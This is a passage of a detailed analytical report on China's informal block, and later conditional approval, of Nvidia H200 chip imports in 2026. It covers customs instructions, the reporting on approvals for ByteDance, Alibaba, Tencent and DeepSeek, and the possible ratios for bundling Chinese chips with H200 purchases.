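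Mao did not say what the position was. AFP had not asked about customs or the meetings with companies, so the answer neither confirms nor denies the stop. In *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, a survey of Chinese commentary on the H200, Wang and Delach write that Mao described American chip restrictions that month as part of a coercive technology policy. The transcripts for 14 and 15 January contain no such remark. Even if Mao made it on another day, it would be a comment on American policy, not an acknowledgement that China had stopped the chip.

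### How each instruction works without a published order

Chinese officials used purchase guidance to discourage companies from ordering the H200. They also used a customs instruction to keep chips from entering the mainland after companies had ordered them.

To import a chip, a company or its broker files a customs declaration describing the goods, usually including the brand and model. Customs checks the papers, may inspect the shipment, collects any duties and taxes, and releases the goods. The importer cannot lawfully take them into the mainland without that release. If customs tells brokers in advance that it will not clear H200s, it may never have to refuse a shipment. Brokers stop filing declarations for the chip because their business depends on customs. Freight companies then have no reason to carry the chips, which stay in Hong Kong or wherever else they are.

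Purchase guidance depends on buyers wanting to stay on good terms with the government. Tom's Hardware calls this "window guidance", a term for informal official pressure that originally described central banks telling commercial banks how much to lend. Officials call a company in and tell it what they want. A large internet company needs the state's permission or goodwill for much else, including data centres, acquisitions and new online services. Few executives would risk those over one order of chips, even if no law forbids the purchase.

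The two instruments also cover different transactions. The customs instruction applies to every importer, but only at the mainland border, while guidance can cover purchases anywhere by the companies that receive it. If ByteDance bought H200s for a data centre in Malaysia, the chips would not pass through Chinese customs, so only guidance could stop the order. Reuters' sources did not say whether the instructions of 13 January extended to sites abroad.

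The guidance allowed necessary purchases, but the customs instruction, as Reuters described it, had no exemption. A university laboratory with permission to buy H200s therefore could not have imported them until someone told customs to let its shipment through.

### The laws China could have cited

Beijing could have used China's Foreign Trade Law to restrict the chip. As it stood in January 2026, the law allowed the government to restrict or prohibit imports to protect national security. It provided only for restrictions, however, when the aim was to help establish a particular domestic industry. A security argument would therefore have supported a complete ban more easily than an argument about protecting Huawei.

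The law also required the commerce ministry and other departments to publish lists of restricted and prohibited goods, and it let them temporarily restrict unlisted goods with the approval of the State Council, China's cabinet. Customs enforces such decisions but does not normally make them, so the instruction to brokers probably carried out another body's decision. The NDRC and MIIT are the obvious candidates because they had led the December meetings.

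Beijing could also use cybersecurity law against the H200, as its internet regulator had done against the H20 in July 2025. The laws the regulator cited then could support demands for information about the H200 or a formal security review. In May 2023, the regulator announced that products from the American memory maker Micron had failed such a review and that operators of critical infrastructure should stop buying them. A similar decision on the H200 would have needed a finding about the chip itself. It might also not have covered many commercial buyers, since the Micron decision applied only to critical infrastructure.

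No one has reported that officials cited any of these laws in January. The lack of a published measure is a legal weakness, because China promised when it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001 to enforce only trade measures it had published. The United States was not well placed to complain, however, since it had restricted chip exports to China for years on security grounds.

### Why officials could easily change course

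Beijing could easily withdraw its unpublished instruction because there was no text to repeal. An official could end the block by telling companies that they could order the chips and telling customs to clear the shipments. No agency had taken responsibility for the decision or given reasons for it, so none would have to explain a reversal. BIS, by contrast, had to change its licensing policy through a formal rule that lawyers, members of Congress and Nvidia's competitors could read.

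Officials could also relax the block for one company at a time. A published ban with exemptions would normally need criteria, and a company that met them could complain if officials turned it down. With private instructions, the government could let one buyer import H200s and refuse a competitor without giving either a reason. It could also adjust the number of chips allowed as Chinese manufacturers increased output or as talks with Washington went well or badly.

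This flexibility left companies uncertain. They had no document to show a supplier or lender, no end date for the restriction and no obvious decision to appeal against. A cautious company would probably do more than officials had asked, because it could not tell where the limits were. The South China Morning Post's sources called H200 orders "super sensitive" and did not know when the authorities would approve imports.

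### What the sources did not know

Reuters' sources said the authorities had given no reason for the instructions. Analysts inferred possible motives from the circumstances, including protecting Chinese chipmakers and gaining leverage over Washington.

The sources also did not know whether this was a formal ban or a temporary measure. On 15 January Nikkei Asia reported, citing two people, that the central government was writing rules on the total number of advanced foreign chips that companies could buy, which would allow some sales. Reuters could not immediately verify this (*China drafting purchase rules for Nvidia H200 chips, Nikkei Asia reports*, 2026), but it fits what officials had reportedly discussed since December and makes a temporary stop more likely than a permanent one. Because rules for further purchases were apparently still being prepared, The Decoder was premature in concluding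 on 13 January that Beijing appeared to have chosen to protect its chip industry over giving AI developers easy access to American processors.

Reuters also could not establish whether the instructions covered existing orders or only new ones. There was a precedent for including existing orders, because in September 2025 the internet regulator had told companies to terminate theirs for the RTX Pro 6000D, according to Bloomberg Government. While customs refused every H200, no order could be delivered either way. But a buyer that had to cancel might lose what it had paid, while one that only had to wait might still get its chips.

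### Two million orders and a stock of 700,000

Two sources told Reuters for a story published on 31 December that Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s for delivery in 2026. Most of the orders came from large internet companies. Nvidia had 700,000 chips in stock, enough for about a third of the orders. About 100,000 of these were GH200s, which combine a Hopper chip with an Nvidia CPU. Nvidia had asked TSMC to make more, and one source expected that work to begin in the second quarter of 2026.

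Two million H200s would cost $54 billion at about $27,000 each. A module of eight cost about 1.5 million yuan, compared with 1.2 million for eight H20s before those became unavailable. Chinese companies found the price attractive partly because they would have paid 25 per cent more for about six times the computing speed. The South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance planned to spend about 100 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2026 if China allowed H200 sales. That would buy roughly 530,000 H200s at the module price if ByteDance bought nothing else.

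Nvidia probably could not have delivered two million H200s to China. Under the American volume cap, it would first have needed to ship at least four million to customers in the United States. The Financial Times reported lower demand, with Nvidia expecting more than one million orders from Chinese clients. Some companies may also have ordered more than they needed because they expected Beijing or Nvidia to ration the chips.

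Whether they could safely do so depended on the payment terms, which are in dispute. Two people told Reuters in early January that Nvidia required Chinese customers to pay in full when they ordered, with no right to cancel, get a refund or change the configuration. One of them said that in special cases a customer could offer commercial insurance or assets as security instead of cash. Nvidia had sometimes accepted a deposit in the past. Under the reported terms, a Chinese buyer would bear the loss if Beijing refused the import.

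Nvidia denied this on 13 January, saying that it did not require payment in advance and "would never require customers to pay for products they do not receive", according to Reuters' *Nvidia says no upfront payment needed for its H200 chips* (2026). Nvidia also disputed a report by The Information that some Chinese server makers had placed non-refundable orders. The company had an obvious interest in reassuring customers whose government was discouraging them from buying.

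The size of the orders is some reason to doubt that the strict terms applied to everyone. If they had, Chinese companies would have had to pay Nvidia about $54 billion in advance, or put up security for it, when their government had not approved the chips and Nvidia did not have most of them. More likely, Nvidia demanded strict terms for some orders, perhaps those it meant to fill from stock, and the orders for many of the two million chips were less firm. Server makers that buy from Nvidia and sell to internet companies may also have imposed their own terms.

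### Suppliers stop work

Nvidia had been preparing to deliver quickly. Reuters reported in December that the first chips, from existing stock, would arrive before the Lunar New Year holiday in mid-February. The Financial Times later reported that suppliers had been working around the clock to prepare for deliveries as early as March.

On 16 January the paper reported that makers of H200 parts, including the printed circuit board, had paused production because customs had blocked the chips. The Azerbaijani news agency Report attributes this to two people with knowledge of the matter (*Nvidia suppliers halt H200 output after China blocks chip shipments*, 2026). Reuters could not immediately verify it, and Nvidia did not immediately respond to a request for comment (*Nvidia H200 chip parts suppliers halt output after China blocks shipments*).

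The pause affected parts, and neither account says that TSMC had stopped making the chips. The existing stock of chips still needed parts, because a processor has to be mounted on a circuit board with other components before a data centre can use it. A supplier that kept making H200 boards risked being left with products that only Nvidia's Chinese customers wanted, since many American buyers were moving to Blackwell. Stopping early limited that risk, but it also prevented deliveries from resuming at full speed as soon as Beijing changed its mind.

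Chinese companies with an "urgent need" for H200s were asking resellers about them, the South China Morning Post reported, and a black-market server with eight of the chips cost about $330,000 (2.3 million yuan), 50 per cent more than Nvidia's list price for China. In December Reuters had put the grey-market price of an eight-chip module at just over 1.75 million yuan. If the two figures describe similar equipment, the price had risen by about 30 per cent in a few weeks, probably in part because smuggling had become riskier while customs was looking for the chip.

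Jack Tsai, the president of the Taiwanese manufacturer Inventec, was one of the few people in the supply chain to discuss the stop under his own name. He told a press conference in Taipei that the United States was basically open to the trade, but "at the moment it appears to be stuck on the China side", Reuters reported on 20 January. Inventec builds servers for Chinese customers mainly at a factory in Shanghai, so it would need to get H200s through Chinese customs before it could build servers with them.

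## The approval for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent

Within ten days of telling technology companies not to buy H200s unless necessary, Chinese officials told three of the largest to prepare orders. Bloomberg reported on 23 January that regulators had recently given Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance "in-principle approval" to move to the next stage of preparing purchases (republished by Advisor Perspectives as *China Tells Alibaba, Tech Firms to Ready Nvidia H200 Orders*, 2026). The companies could now discuss specifics, such as how many chips they needed. Officials had already asked the three for estimates in December, so the talks had probably moved on to how many chips they would be allowed to buy.

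Bloomberg attributed this to people familiar with the matter, without saying how many. Nvidia declined to comment, and neither the commerce ministry nor the three companies responded. Nvidia's shares rose by as much as 2.6 per cent in New York on the report.

Bloomberg noted that its story ran counter to recent reports of a block, but both could be true, because officials could tell the three companies to prepare orders while customs kept refusing the chip.

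### How the Reuters story changed during 28 January

Reuters reported the approval on Wednesday 28 January and revised the story at least twice as it found more sources. The first version went out at 12:33 p.m. Beijing time, according to a copy posted on a Taiwanese forum, TyuzuChou's *傳中國已批准進口首批輝達H200 AI晶片* (2026). It cited two people, who declined to name the companies. Reuters had published a second version by 4:25 p.m. Beijing time, judging by the time stamp on The Sunday Guardian's *Exclusive-China approves first batch of Nvidia H200 chip imports, sources say* (2026). This version added a third source, the companies' names and a firmer number.

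The conditions came last and were public by about 2 a.m. Beijing time on Thursday, when the intelligence firm Stratfor published *Beijing Conditionally Allows Some Nvidia H200 Chip Imports* (2026). The three versions are preserved in Business Recorder's *China gives green light to importing first batch of Nvidia's H200* (2026), TRT World and The Standard.

| | First version | Second version | Final version |
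|---|---|---|---|
| People cited for the approval | Two | Three | Four |
| Number of chips | Several hundred thousand | More than 400,000 | More than 400,000 |
| Companies | "Primarily" three internet companies, unnamed | ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent | ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent |
| Conditions on the approval | None reported | None reported | Attached, but still undecided |
| Who dated the approval to Jensen Huang's visit | "The sources" | "The sources" | One source |

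All three versions describe other companies joining a queue for later approvals. Reuters could not establish how many of them would be approved or what criteria officials were using.

Midday reports said China had approved several hundred thousand chips for import. By the end of the day, additional sources had said that the approval came with conditions, which nobody could yet describe, and a fifth source had said that customers were not using it.

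Reuters did not say where any of its four sources worked. If they were all at the same company, or had heard the news from the same official, four sources would be little better than one. Other news organisations provide some further support. The Wall Street Journal reported the same day that Alibaba, ByteDance and others could receive a first batch of several hundred thousand H200s, and that officials would probably approve more within weeks, according to *Nvidia boss hopeful of China allowing chip sales* (2026), an AFP story published by Space Daily. The regulatory news service MLex gave a similar account on 29 January in *China greenlights initial Nvidia H200 orders under 70:30 purchase ratio* (2026) but, unlike Reuters, reported that officials had already fixed a ratio of Nvidia to Chinese chips.

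These outlets may have shared sources too. Still, four news organisations published broadly consistent accounts within a week, and two of them, Bloomberg and Reuters, named all three companies. Officials had quite likely given the three companies some form of permission by 28 January.

### What the companies had permission to do

The first version of the Reuters story opened with China approving chips "for import", while the final version opened with approval for three companies to buy them. Reuters did not explain the change, and its later stories use both terms. The difference mattered because approval to buy lifted the guidance against ordering for these three companies, but Reuters did not report that customs had withdrawn its instruction to brokers.

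On 30 January, a Reuters story about DeepSeek gave the first indication of who had made the decision. Its two sources said the industry ministry (MIIT) and the commerce ministry (MOFCOM) had approved the purchases by all four companies, according to The Standard's *China conditionally approves DeepSeek to buy Nvidia's H200 chips*. One source added that the state planner (NDRC) was deciding the conditions. This account of the approvals does not mention customs, which fits the view that customs was carrying out another body's decision in mid-January. Customs would presumably have waited for new instructions before clearing any chips.

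A company with an approval therefore still had to wait for the NDRC to settle the conditions, and then accept them. It then had to order the chips from Nvidia, which needed a US export licence for that buyer. Only after that could the chips reach a Chinese port and go through customs. Almost seven months later, ByteDance and Tencent had received 10,000 H200s each, according to *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips* (Moon, 2026), an Engadget article citing the Financial Times. Their combined 20,000 chips were at most 5 per cent of the number in the January report.

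### Huang's trip through Shanghai, Beijing and Taipei

Huang arrived in Shanghai on 23 January, the day of the Bloomberg story. He inspected a new office there and answered employees' questions, according to TechNode's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang visits China, inspects new Shanghai office* (2026). Yicai Global's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Draws Crowds While Shopping at Wet Market in Shanghai* describes him buying fruit at a food market the next day before a Lunar New Year staff party. He reached Beijing on 25 January, reportedly went on to Shenzhen, and landed in Taipei at 1 p.m. on 29 January.

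Accounts of the trip's purpose differ. *Nvidia CEO in Shanghai amid China regulatory headwinds* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Michael West Media, calls the timing routine because Huang was there to begin Nvidia's annual celebrations with its Chinese staff. Ma's *Nvidia CEO visiting Shanghai as US eases curbs on H200 chips* (China Daily, 2026) cites sources who said he would also meet important Chinese clients. The Standard's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang explores Shanghai wet market* cites sources who believed he had come to resolve problems with chip sales, though he reportedly did not discuss the H200 in detail with staff in Shanghai. Business Recorder's *Nvidia's CEO says China is still finalising license for H200* (2026) reports that Huang said afterwards he had visited customers, partners and government officials. Reuters did not report which officials he met or what they discussed.

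Some people concluded that the visit had led to the approval. HotHardware's *China Shifts Stance On NVIDIA H200 Chip Imports During CEO's Visit* says that Huang's arrival had "evidently gotten the ball moving". The evidence for this is that one source in the final version of the Reuters story said officials had granted the approvals during the visit. Reuters had earlier attributed this timing to "the sources" in general, so perhaps the people it reached later did not know when officials had acted.

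The timing of Bloomberg's story makes it hard to credit Huang with the change of direction. Bloomberg Tax's *China Tells Alibaba, Tech Firms to Ready Nvidia H200 Orders* (2026) has a time stamp equivalent to 10:40 p.m. in Shanghai on the day he arrived, and regulators had already granted approval in principle by then. He was still two days away from Beijing. Any meeting there could have affected the final number or when the companies were told, but officials had apparently already decided to let the three companies go ahead in some form.

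Huang also visits China often, at least three times in 2025, so an approval could easily coincide with one of his trips. He met the commerce minister in July 2025, and the internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20 later that month, so access to senior officials had not guaranteed good treatment. Trump's planned visit in April gave Beijing another reason to act around this time. Semafor's *China approves first batch of Nvidia H200 chip imports* (2026) connected the approval with Trump's visit and did not mention Huang's.

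Reuters' source gave only the timing of the approval, which does not show that Huang caused it. To show that, someone with knowledge of his meetings would have to say that the decision was still open when he arrived and that something he said or offered settled it. Officials may have timed the approval as a courtesy to Huang without his having persuaded anyone.

### "Fake news" in Taipei

When reporters in Taipei asked Huang about the Reuters story on 29 January, he called it "fake news" and said Nvidia had received no formal purchase orders, according to Focus Taiwan's *Nvidia H200 China sales await Beijing nod* (2026), from Taiwan's Central News Agency. He said Chinese officials were "still deciding" and Nvidia was waiting patiently. Reuters gave a milder account, in which he said Nvidia had not received such information.

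He seems to have repeated the denial a day or two later. TVBS News, a Taiwanese broadcaster, reported that when asked about approvals for four companies, including DeepSeek, he denied receiving a formal notification or any orders. Reuters first reported DeepSeek's approval on 30 January.

Huang's statement about orders is consistent with Reuters' earlier report. The fifth source in the final version of that report said the licences were too restrictive and customers were not yet converting their approvals into purchase orders. If so, Nvidia would have had no orders on 29 January despite the approvals. Beijing was also giving its permission to the Chinese buyers, not to Nvidia, so the company might learn of it only when a customer placed an order. Huang had likewise told reporters in early January to expect purchase orders rather than an announcement.

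This does not explain "fake news", which is a much stronger claim than saying he had not been told. PC Gamer's *DeepSeek has reportedly been given conditional approval by the Chinese government* suggests that officials may have made the decision after he spoke, or that he was reluctant to confirm a deal whose terms were still open. The first suggestion can explain his remark only for DeepSeek, because Reuters had published its story on the other three companies a day before he landed in Taipei. The second is plausible, because Huang had just spent several days in China and needed a favourable decision from officials, so he had little to gain by announcing it before they did.

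It is also unclear whether Huang meant a Chinese or an American licence when he said that "the actual license for H200 is being finalised". Reuters took it to be Chinese, but in his next sentence Huang said he hoped the Chinese government would "also" allow Nvidia to sell the chip, which makes more sense if the licence was American. The American paperwork was certainly unfinished. Reuters reported on 4 February that the United States had been willing for about two weeks to license sales to ByteDance, but that Nvidia had not accepted the proposed terms for checking customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Chip Sale to ByteDance Subject to US Govt Conditions* (2026).

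The same doubt applies to the fifth source's complaint. Reuters placed it directly after the sentence on China's conditions, so "licenses" most naturally refers to the Chinese approvals. If the source meant the American licences, or both, Washington was partly to blame for the missing orders.

Huang told reporters on 17 March that many Chinese customers had placed purchase orders, according to Axios' *Nvidia restarting production for H200 chips for sales in China* (2026). But a source at a Chinese company told Reuters that Nvidia had said they could order, and that they still did not know whether Beijing had given final approval. The Reuters story, carried by GDN Online, describes the January approvals as "preliminary", which fits the evidence better than the first Reuters headline or Huang's dismissal of it.

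### The foreign ministry's answer

AFP asked the Chinese foreign ministry on 29 January to confirm the approval and say what it meant for relations with the United States. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that the ministry had responded to the issue multiple times and referred the reporter to the "competent authorities" for specifics, according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on January 29, 2026* (2026).

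Guo did not deny the story, but that is very weak evidence for it, because the ministry had been just as vague two weeks earlier, when customs was turning the chips away. The ministry's transcript for 28 January, posted about four hours after the first Reuters version, does not mention the H200, and neither does its transcript for 30 January.

In March a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington also referred questions about the chips to "the competent authorities", presumably MIIT, MOFCOM and the NDRC. None of the three had answered Reuters.

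### How large the purchase was

Reuters reported in December that Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s and that Nvidia had 700,000 in stock. The approval for 400,000 chips would cover about 20 per cent of those orders, or up to 40 per cent of demand if the Financial Times' lower figure of more than one million is more accurate.

Huang's statement that Nvidia had no purchase orders is a reason to treat both demand figures with caution. He may have defined the term narrowly, for example as orders that Nvidia had formally accepted, but his statement is further evidence that many of the two million orders were not firm.

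The comparison with Nvidia's stock is more reliable. The 400,000 chips are 57 per cent of the 700,000 in stock, or two-thirds excluding the GH200s. Nvidia could in principle have supplied all three companies without ordering more chips from TSMC, with about 300,000 left for the companies in the queue.

400,000 H200s would cost $10.8 billion at the $27,000 a chip that Reuters had reported. The price in yuan for modules of eight chips gives nearly the same result, 75 billion yuan. HotHardware estimated $12 billion to $16 billion, using an unsourced price of $30,000 to $40,000 a chip. Reuters' price is the better guide because it was specifically for Chinese customers. The price also varied with the buyer and the size of the order, according to an article on the site of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, so three companies buying on this scale would probably pay less than most.

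A sale of $10.8 billion would be more than twice what Nvidia earned from the H20 in its last quarter before the American restrictions of April 2025. The US government could collect up to $2.7 billion from its 25 per cent tariff if importers declared the chips at their selling price. But ByteDance alone had reportedly budgeted a third more for Nvidia chips in 2026 than the total cost of the H200s that all three companies could now buy.

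### How the three companies shared the total

Reuters did not report how many chips each company could buy. An equal split would give each about 133,000, but there is no particular reason to expect one. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia has received POs from Chinese customers* cites earlier reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had each been ready to order more than 200,000. Granting both requests in full would have used up about 400,000 chips, leaving Tencent only whatever the approval allowed beyond that number. Either Tencent's share was small or at least one of the others got less than it wanted.

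The August deliveries do not show how the chips were divided, because ByteDance and Tencent received the same number and it was a small fraction of any likely share. There may also have been other buyers, since Reuters first reported that officials had allocated the batch "primarily" to three internet companies. Later versions of the story omit that word and attribute the whole total to the three.

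Reuters also did not report how long the companies had to use their approvals, or whether 400,000 was a ceiling or the amount they had agreed to buy. Both details affect how much the approvals were worth to the companies. A company with two years to buy might wait for better terms or a better chip, while one whose approval expired in the spring would have to accept whatever conditions the NDRC chose.

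## The conditions Beijing attached

The Chinese government had not settled its conditions for buying H200s when it approved the purchases in January 2026. Two people told Reuters that the industry ministry (MIIT) and the commerce ministry (MOFCOM) had granted the approvals, but only one of them said that the state planner (NDRC) would set the terms.

That person was probably right. The NDRC and MIIT had led the December meetings about the H200, and Tom's Hardware writes that both had overseen AI chip purchases since 2022. MOFCOM's role is harder to explain, since accounts of those meetings do not mention it. It may have become involved because the chip was by then a subject of trade talks with Washington. If the account is correct, the two ministries that approved the purchases did not control the terms.

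### What officials reportedly asked for

No Chinese agency is known to have published the text of any condition by June 2026. Companies heard about them in meetings, and everyone else relied on anonymous sources. Some of the conditions were only ideas when they were reported, while officials had already given others as instructions:

| Condition | Reported by | Status when reported |
|---|---|---|
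| Explain why Chinese chips are not good enough | Financial Times, December 2025 | Proposal |
| Match H200s with Chinese chips (the bundling ratio) | Reuters and The Information, December 2025; MLex, January 2026 | Proposal in December; a fixed rule according to MLex |
| Keep H200s out of finance and energy | The Information, December 2025 | Proposal |
| Keep H200s from the military, sensitive government agencies, critical infrastructure and state-owned companies | Bloomberg, January 2026 | Planned, with possible exceptions |
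| Buy only when necessary | Reuters and The Information, January 2026 | Instruction given in meetings |
| Buy only in special circumstances, such as university research | The Information, January 2026 | Instruction given to some companies |
| Limit the total number of advanced foreign chips | Nikkei Asia, January 2026 | Draft rules |

Officials had previously asked companies to justify buying Nvidia chips. Wu and Olcott (2025), in *China tells Alibaba, ByteDance to justify purchases of Nvidia AI chips*, reported that MIIT and other regulators wanted to know why companies were ordering H20s instead of Chinese chips. Capital Brief's *Beijing to limit access to Nvidia's H200 chips* describes a similar plan for the H200. Buyers would probably need approval and have to explain why Chinese suppliers could not meet their needs. Regulators had not yet made a final decision, according to Benzinga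 (2025).

The January instruction to buy only when necessary set much the same test, but companies had no procedure for passing it. The test should have been easier to pass for the H200 than for the H20, because Chinese chips already rivalled the H20 and none matched the H200. Officials apparently kept the idea, since in July 2026 they reportedly required companies to state how many chips they wanted and why (The Straits Times, *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says*, 2026).

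The limits on who could use the chips had a security purpose. Bloomberg's *China to approve Nvidia H200 chip purchases as soon as 1Q* compares them with earlier Chinese measures against Apple devices and Micron's memory chips. Barred organisations could still apply, and officials would review each case, so the limits were closer to a presumption of denial than a complete ban. The South China Morning Post separately reported that access would stay tight for state-backed companies, including telecom operators, according to *China approves import of high-end Nvidia AI chips*.

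Officials had not said what they meant by critical infrastructure. China's 2021 regulations on it cover energy, finance and telecommunications, among other sectors, so the reports about banks, power companies and telecom operators may all describe parts of one condition. Cloud computing is a harder problem because, as Bloomberg points out, private companies such as Alibaba and Baidu provide computing to many state firms and government agencies. If Alibaba rented H200s to a state-owned bank, a private company would own the chips but the bank would be using them. Alibaba could avoid this problem by keeping its H200s for its own models, or by putting them in separate data centres that state clients could not use.

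Of the conditions, the preference for research is the hardest to reconcile with the later approvals. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing reportedly limiting H200 purchases to those with ‘special circumstances’* took The Information's report to mean that probably only university laboratories could buy the chips. Two weeks later, officials approved purchases by three internet companies and DeepSeek. They may have dropped the preference or counted the development of large AI models as research. *In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances self-reliance goals with AI growth*, a comment from MERICS, a German research institute on China, gives some support to the second explanation. It describes a policy of allowing limited imports for a few companies that build large general-purpose models, while steering smaller companies towards the Chinese chipmakers Huawei and Cambricon.

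Nikkei Asia reported a limit on total purchases, which is compatible with the other reported conditions. A company could not raise this limit by buying more Chinese chips, as it could under a bundling ratio. The approval of 400,000 H200s in January may have been the first use of the limit, but no source has connected the two.

China's cabinet, the State Council, published two regulations on supply chain security in the spring. A source told Reuters in May that the regulations had prompted a government-wide effort to find and remove foreign dependencies in critical technology infrastructure, according to The Standard. This increased scrutiny of H200 orders, but Reuters did not report that either regulation set terms for buying the chip.

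### How many Chinese chips a bundling ratio would require

Accounts of the bundling ratio conflict. Reuters' *Nvidia May Boost H200 Production on Surging China Demand* (2025) cites two people who said it had been proposed at the December meetings. In early January The Information expected Beijing to make purchases of Chinese chips mandatory, according to RTÉ's *China asks some tech firms to halt Nvidia orders*. Bloomberg's sources said on 23 January that Beijing would "encourage" such purchases as a condition for approval but had set no exact number (Advisor Perspectives carries the story). On 29 January MLex reported a mandatory ratio of 70 Nvidia chips to 30 Chinese chips.

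The 70:30 figure was more likely a proposal or a provisional rule than a final one. Reuters was still reporting on 30 January that officials had not settled the conditions, and Wang and Delach, who cover events into March, also describe the quota as something Beijing was exploring. However, MLex may have had a better source than Reuters.

The ratio also means little without knowing what it counts. Suppose a company wants 100,000 H200s and the ratio is either 70:30 or 50:50. An H200 costs about $27,000; assume a Chinese chip costs $18,000. Nori Chiou of the investment firm White Oak Capital Partners told Reuters that the H200 has two to three times the computing performance of the best Chinese chips.

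At a 70:30 ratio, the company must buy 30 units of Chinese chips for every 70 units of H200s. If the ratio applies to the number of chips, its 100,000 H200s require about 43,000 Chinese chips (100,000 × 30/70). If it applies to spending, the H200s cost $2.7 billion, so the company must spend $1.16 billion on Chinese chips, which buys about 64,000. If it applies to computing power, 100,000 H200s equal 200,000 to 300,000 Chinese chips, so the company must buy 30/70 of that, or 86,000 to 129,000.

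| What the ratio counts | Chinese chips needed at 70:30 | Chinese chips needed at 50:50 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 43,000 | 100,000 |
| Money | 64,000 | 150,000 |
| Computing power, H200 twice as fast | 86,000 | 200,000 |
| Computing power, H200 three times as fast | 129,000 | 300,000 |

The strictest version requires seven times as many Chinese chips as the loosest. At the assumed price, those chips would cost about $0.8 billion under the loosest version and about $5.4 billion under the strictest, which is twice the cost of the H200s.

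The methods also give companies different incentives. If officials counted chips, a buyer could meet the ratio with the smallest and cheapest Chinese chips. If they counted spending, Chinese chipmakers could raise their prices, and buyers would need fewer of their chips to meet the ratio. Counting computing power would avoid both problems and favour the fastest Chinese chips, but officials would have to choose a bit length at which to compare speeds.

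Earlier purchases may count toward the ratio, since The Information's version of the proposal took account of Chinese chips that a company already had or planned to buy. A company with 43,000 of them could then meet the loosest ratio without buying more. Alibaba would benefit greatly if officials also counted the AI chips it designs itself, such as the Zhenwu 810E.

A required ratio of H200s to Chinese chips could also limit H200 imports indirectly, because Chinese chipmakers could not meet demand. If the ratio were 70 to 30 by number of chips, the 400,000 H200s approved in January would require about 171,000 Chinese chips. If the three companies could get only 100,000 Chinese chips, they could import no more than about 233,000 H200s.

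### Why a company might have approval and not order

The bundling ratio may be one reason approved companies were not placing orders in January, because Chinese chips are worth less to a company whose software runs on Nvidia chips.

Huawei's chips use the company's own programming platform, CANN, instead of Nvidia's CUDA. A company that uses both kinds of chip has to write and tune its most performance-sensitive code twice, and check that its models behave the same way on each. It will probably also run them in separate clusters, because splitting one training run between chips with different speeds and networks is difficult. A large company can use the Chinese chips for inference, which is easier to move, but it still needs engineers who know both systems.

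These costs effectively raise the price of the H200. Suppose a Chinese chip is worth half of its $18,000 price to the buyer. If the 70:30 ratio counts chips, the buyer must purchase 0.43 Chinese chips with each H200 and loses about $3,900 on them, which is like paying 14 per cent more for the H200. Under the strictest version in the table, the buyer must purchase three Chinese chips with each H200 and loses $27,000, which doubles the price. A company could easily want H200s on the first terms but refuse them on the second, and in January it could not know which terms it would get.

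The uncertainty therefore gave even companies that expected reasonable terms a reason to wait. If a company had to pay $2.7 billion in advance for 100,000 chips with no right to cancel, as Reuters' *Nvidia seeks full upfront payment for H200 chips in China* reported and Nvidia denied, it would be in a weak position when the NDRC announced the ratio. A company that waited could still refuse the terms, although waiting had drawbacks too, since Nvidia's stock was limited and the H200 was getting older.

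Some buyers may also have doubted that the supply would last. Companies that had built their systems around the H20 lost their supply when the United States stopped sales in April 2025. Wang and Delach cite a commentary in Economic Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, arguing that companies would still worry about interruptions after the United States temporarily loosened its controls. A company that had already moved its code to Huawei's chips had more reason to be cautious, because returning to CUDA could mean paying to move it again.

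Companies were waiting for American terms as well as Beijing's. In early February the Financial Times reported that Chinese customers were holding back orders until they knew whether they could get American licences and on what conditions, according to Reuters' *Nvidia AI chip sales to China stalled by US security review*. By May the United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies, and one source told Reuters that buyers had pulled back after guidance from Beijing.

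It is doubtful whether the January approvals ever became permission to buy. In July, Liu reported in The Information that Beijing had not yet given Chinese companies permission (*China Plans to Let Top AI Firms Buy Limited Amount of Nvidia*). This seems to contradict Reuters, but both accounts could be true if the NDRC never finished the conditions, which would have left the companies with an approval they could not use.

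### Where the Chinese and American conditions conflict

Both governments want to keep the H200 from the Chinese military. Washington's concern is that the chip might strengthen the military, while Beijing does not trust the chip. A buyer can satisfy both governments on keeping the chip from the military, but several other kinds of buyer would satisfy only one of them.

A state-owned bank with no military connections might qualify under the American rule, but Beijing planned to bar state-owned companies. A university that does weapons research might suit Beijing's reported preference for research, but the United States would refuse it. The second case is realistic because *How Chinese entities are already using Nvidia's powerful H200 AI chips*, a Reuters review of more than 100 tenders and academic papers, forecasts strong demand from research institutes and the defence industry.

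The American rule requires information about the chips' remote users, and a cloud company's clients may include Chinese government agencies. Beijing could well object to a Chinese company giving those agencies' names to a foreign government, although nobody has reported that it has. The company could bar those agencies from using its H200s, which would help it meet both sets of conditions but make the chips less profitable.

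A company's best argument to Chinese officials is that it needs H200s to train an advanced model that Chinese chips cannot handle. This argument could also cause trouble, because American opponents of the sales object to that use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) warns that the H200 will help China develop better frontier models, and that the American requirements are hard to audit once the chips are in China.

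Two people told Reuters in May that the American licences allowed each approved customer to buy up to 75,000 H200s, according to The Standard. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent would be able to buy 225,000 between them, little more than half of what Beijing had reportedly approved in January.

Bundling would also undermine American hopes that H200 sales would hold back Huawei. Under a bundling ratio, every H200 sold would also bring Chinese chipmakers a sale, and buyers would have to learn to use the Chinese chips. The Institute for Security and Technology lists bundling as one way Beijing can limit the adoption of American chips even after Washington permits the exports.

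The chips must pass through the United States before they reach China. Reuters reported in May that this route had caused unease in Beijing about tampering and hidden vulnerabilities. But Nvidia would lose case-by-case review of its licences if it shipped directly from Taiwan, and buyers can do nothing about this conflict.

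## DeepSeek's conditional approval

On 30 January 2026, two days after its story on ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, Reuters reported that China had also approved H200 purchases by the AI start-up DeepSeek. Its two sources did not say how many chips DeepSeek could buy. They said the conditions were still undecided, as they were for the other three companies. DeepSeek and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

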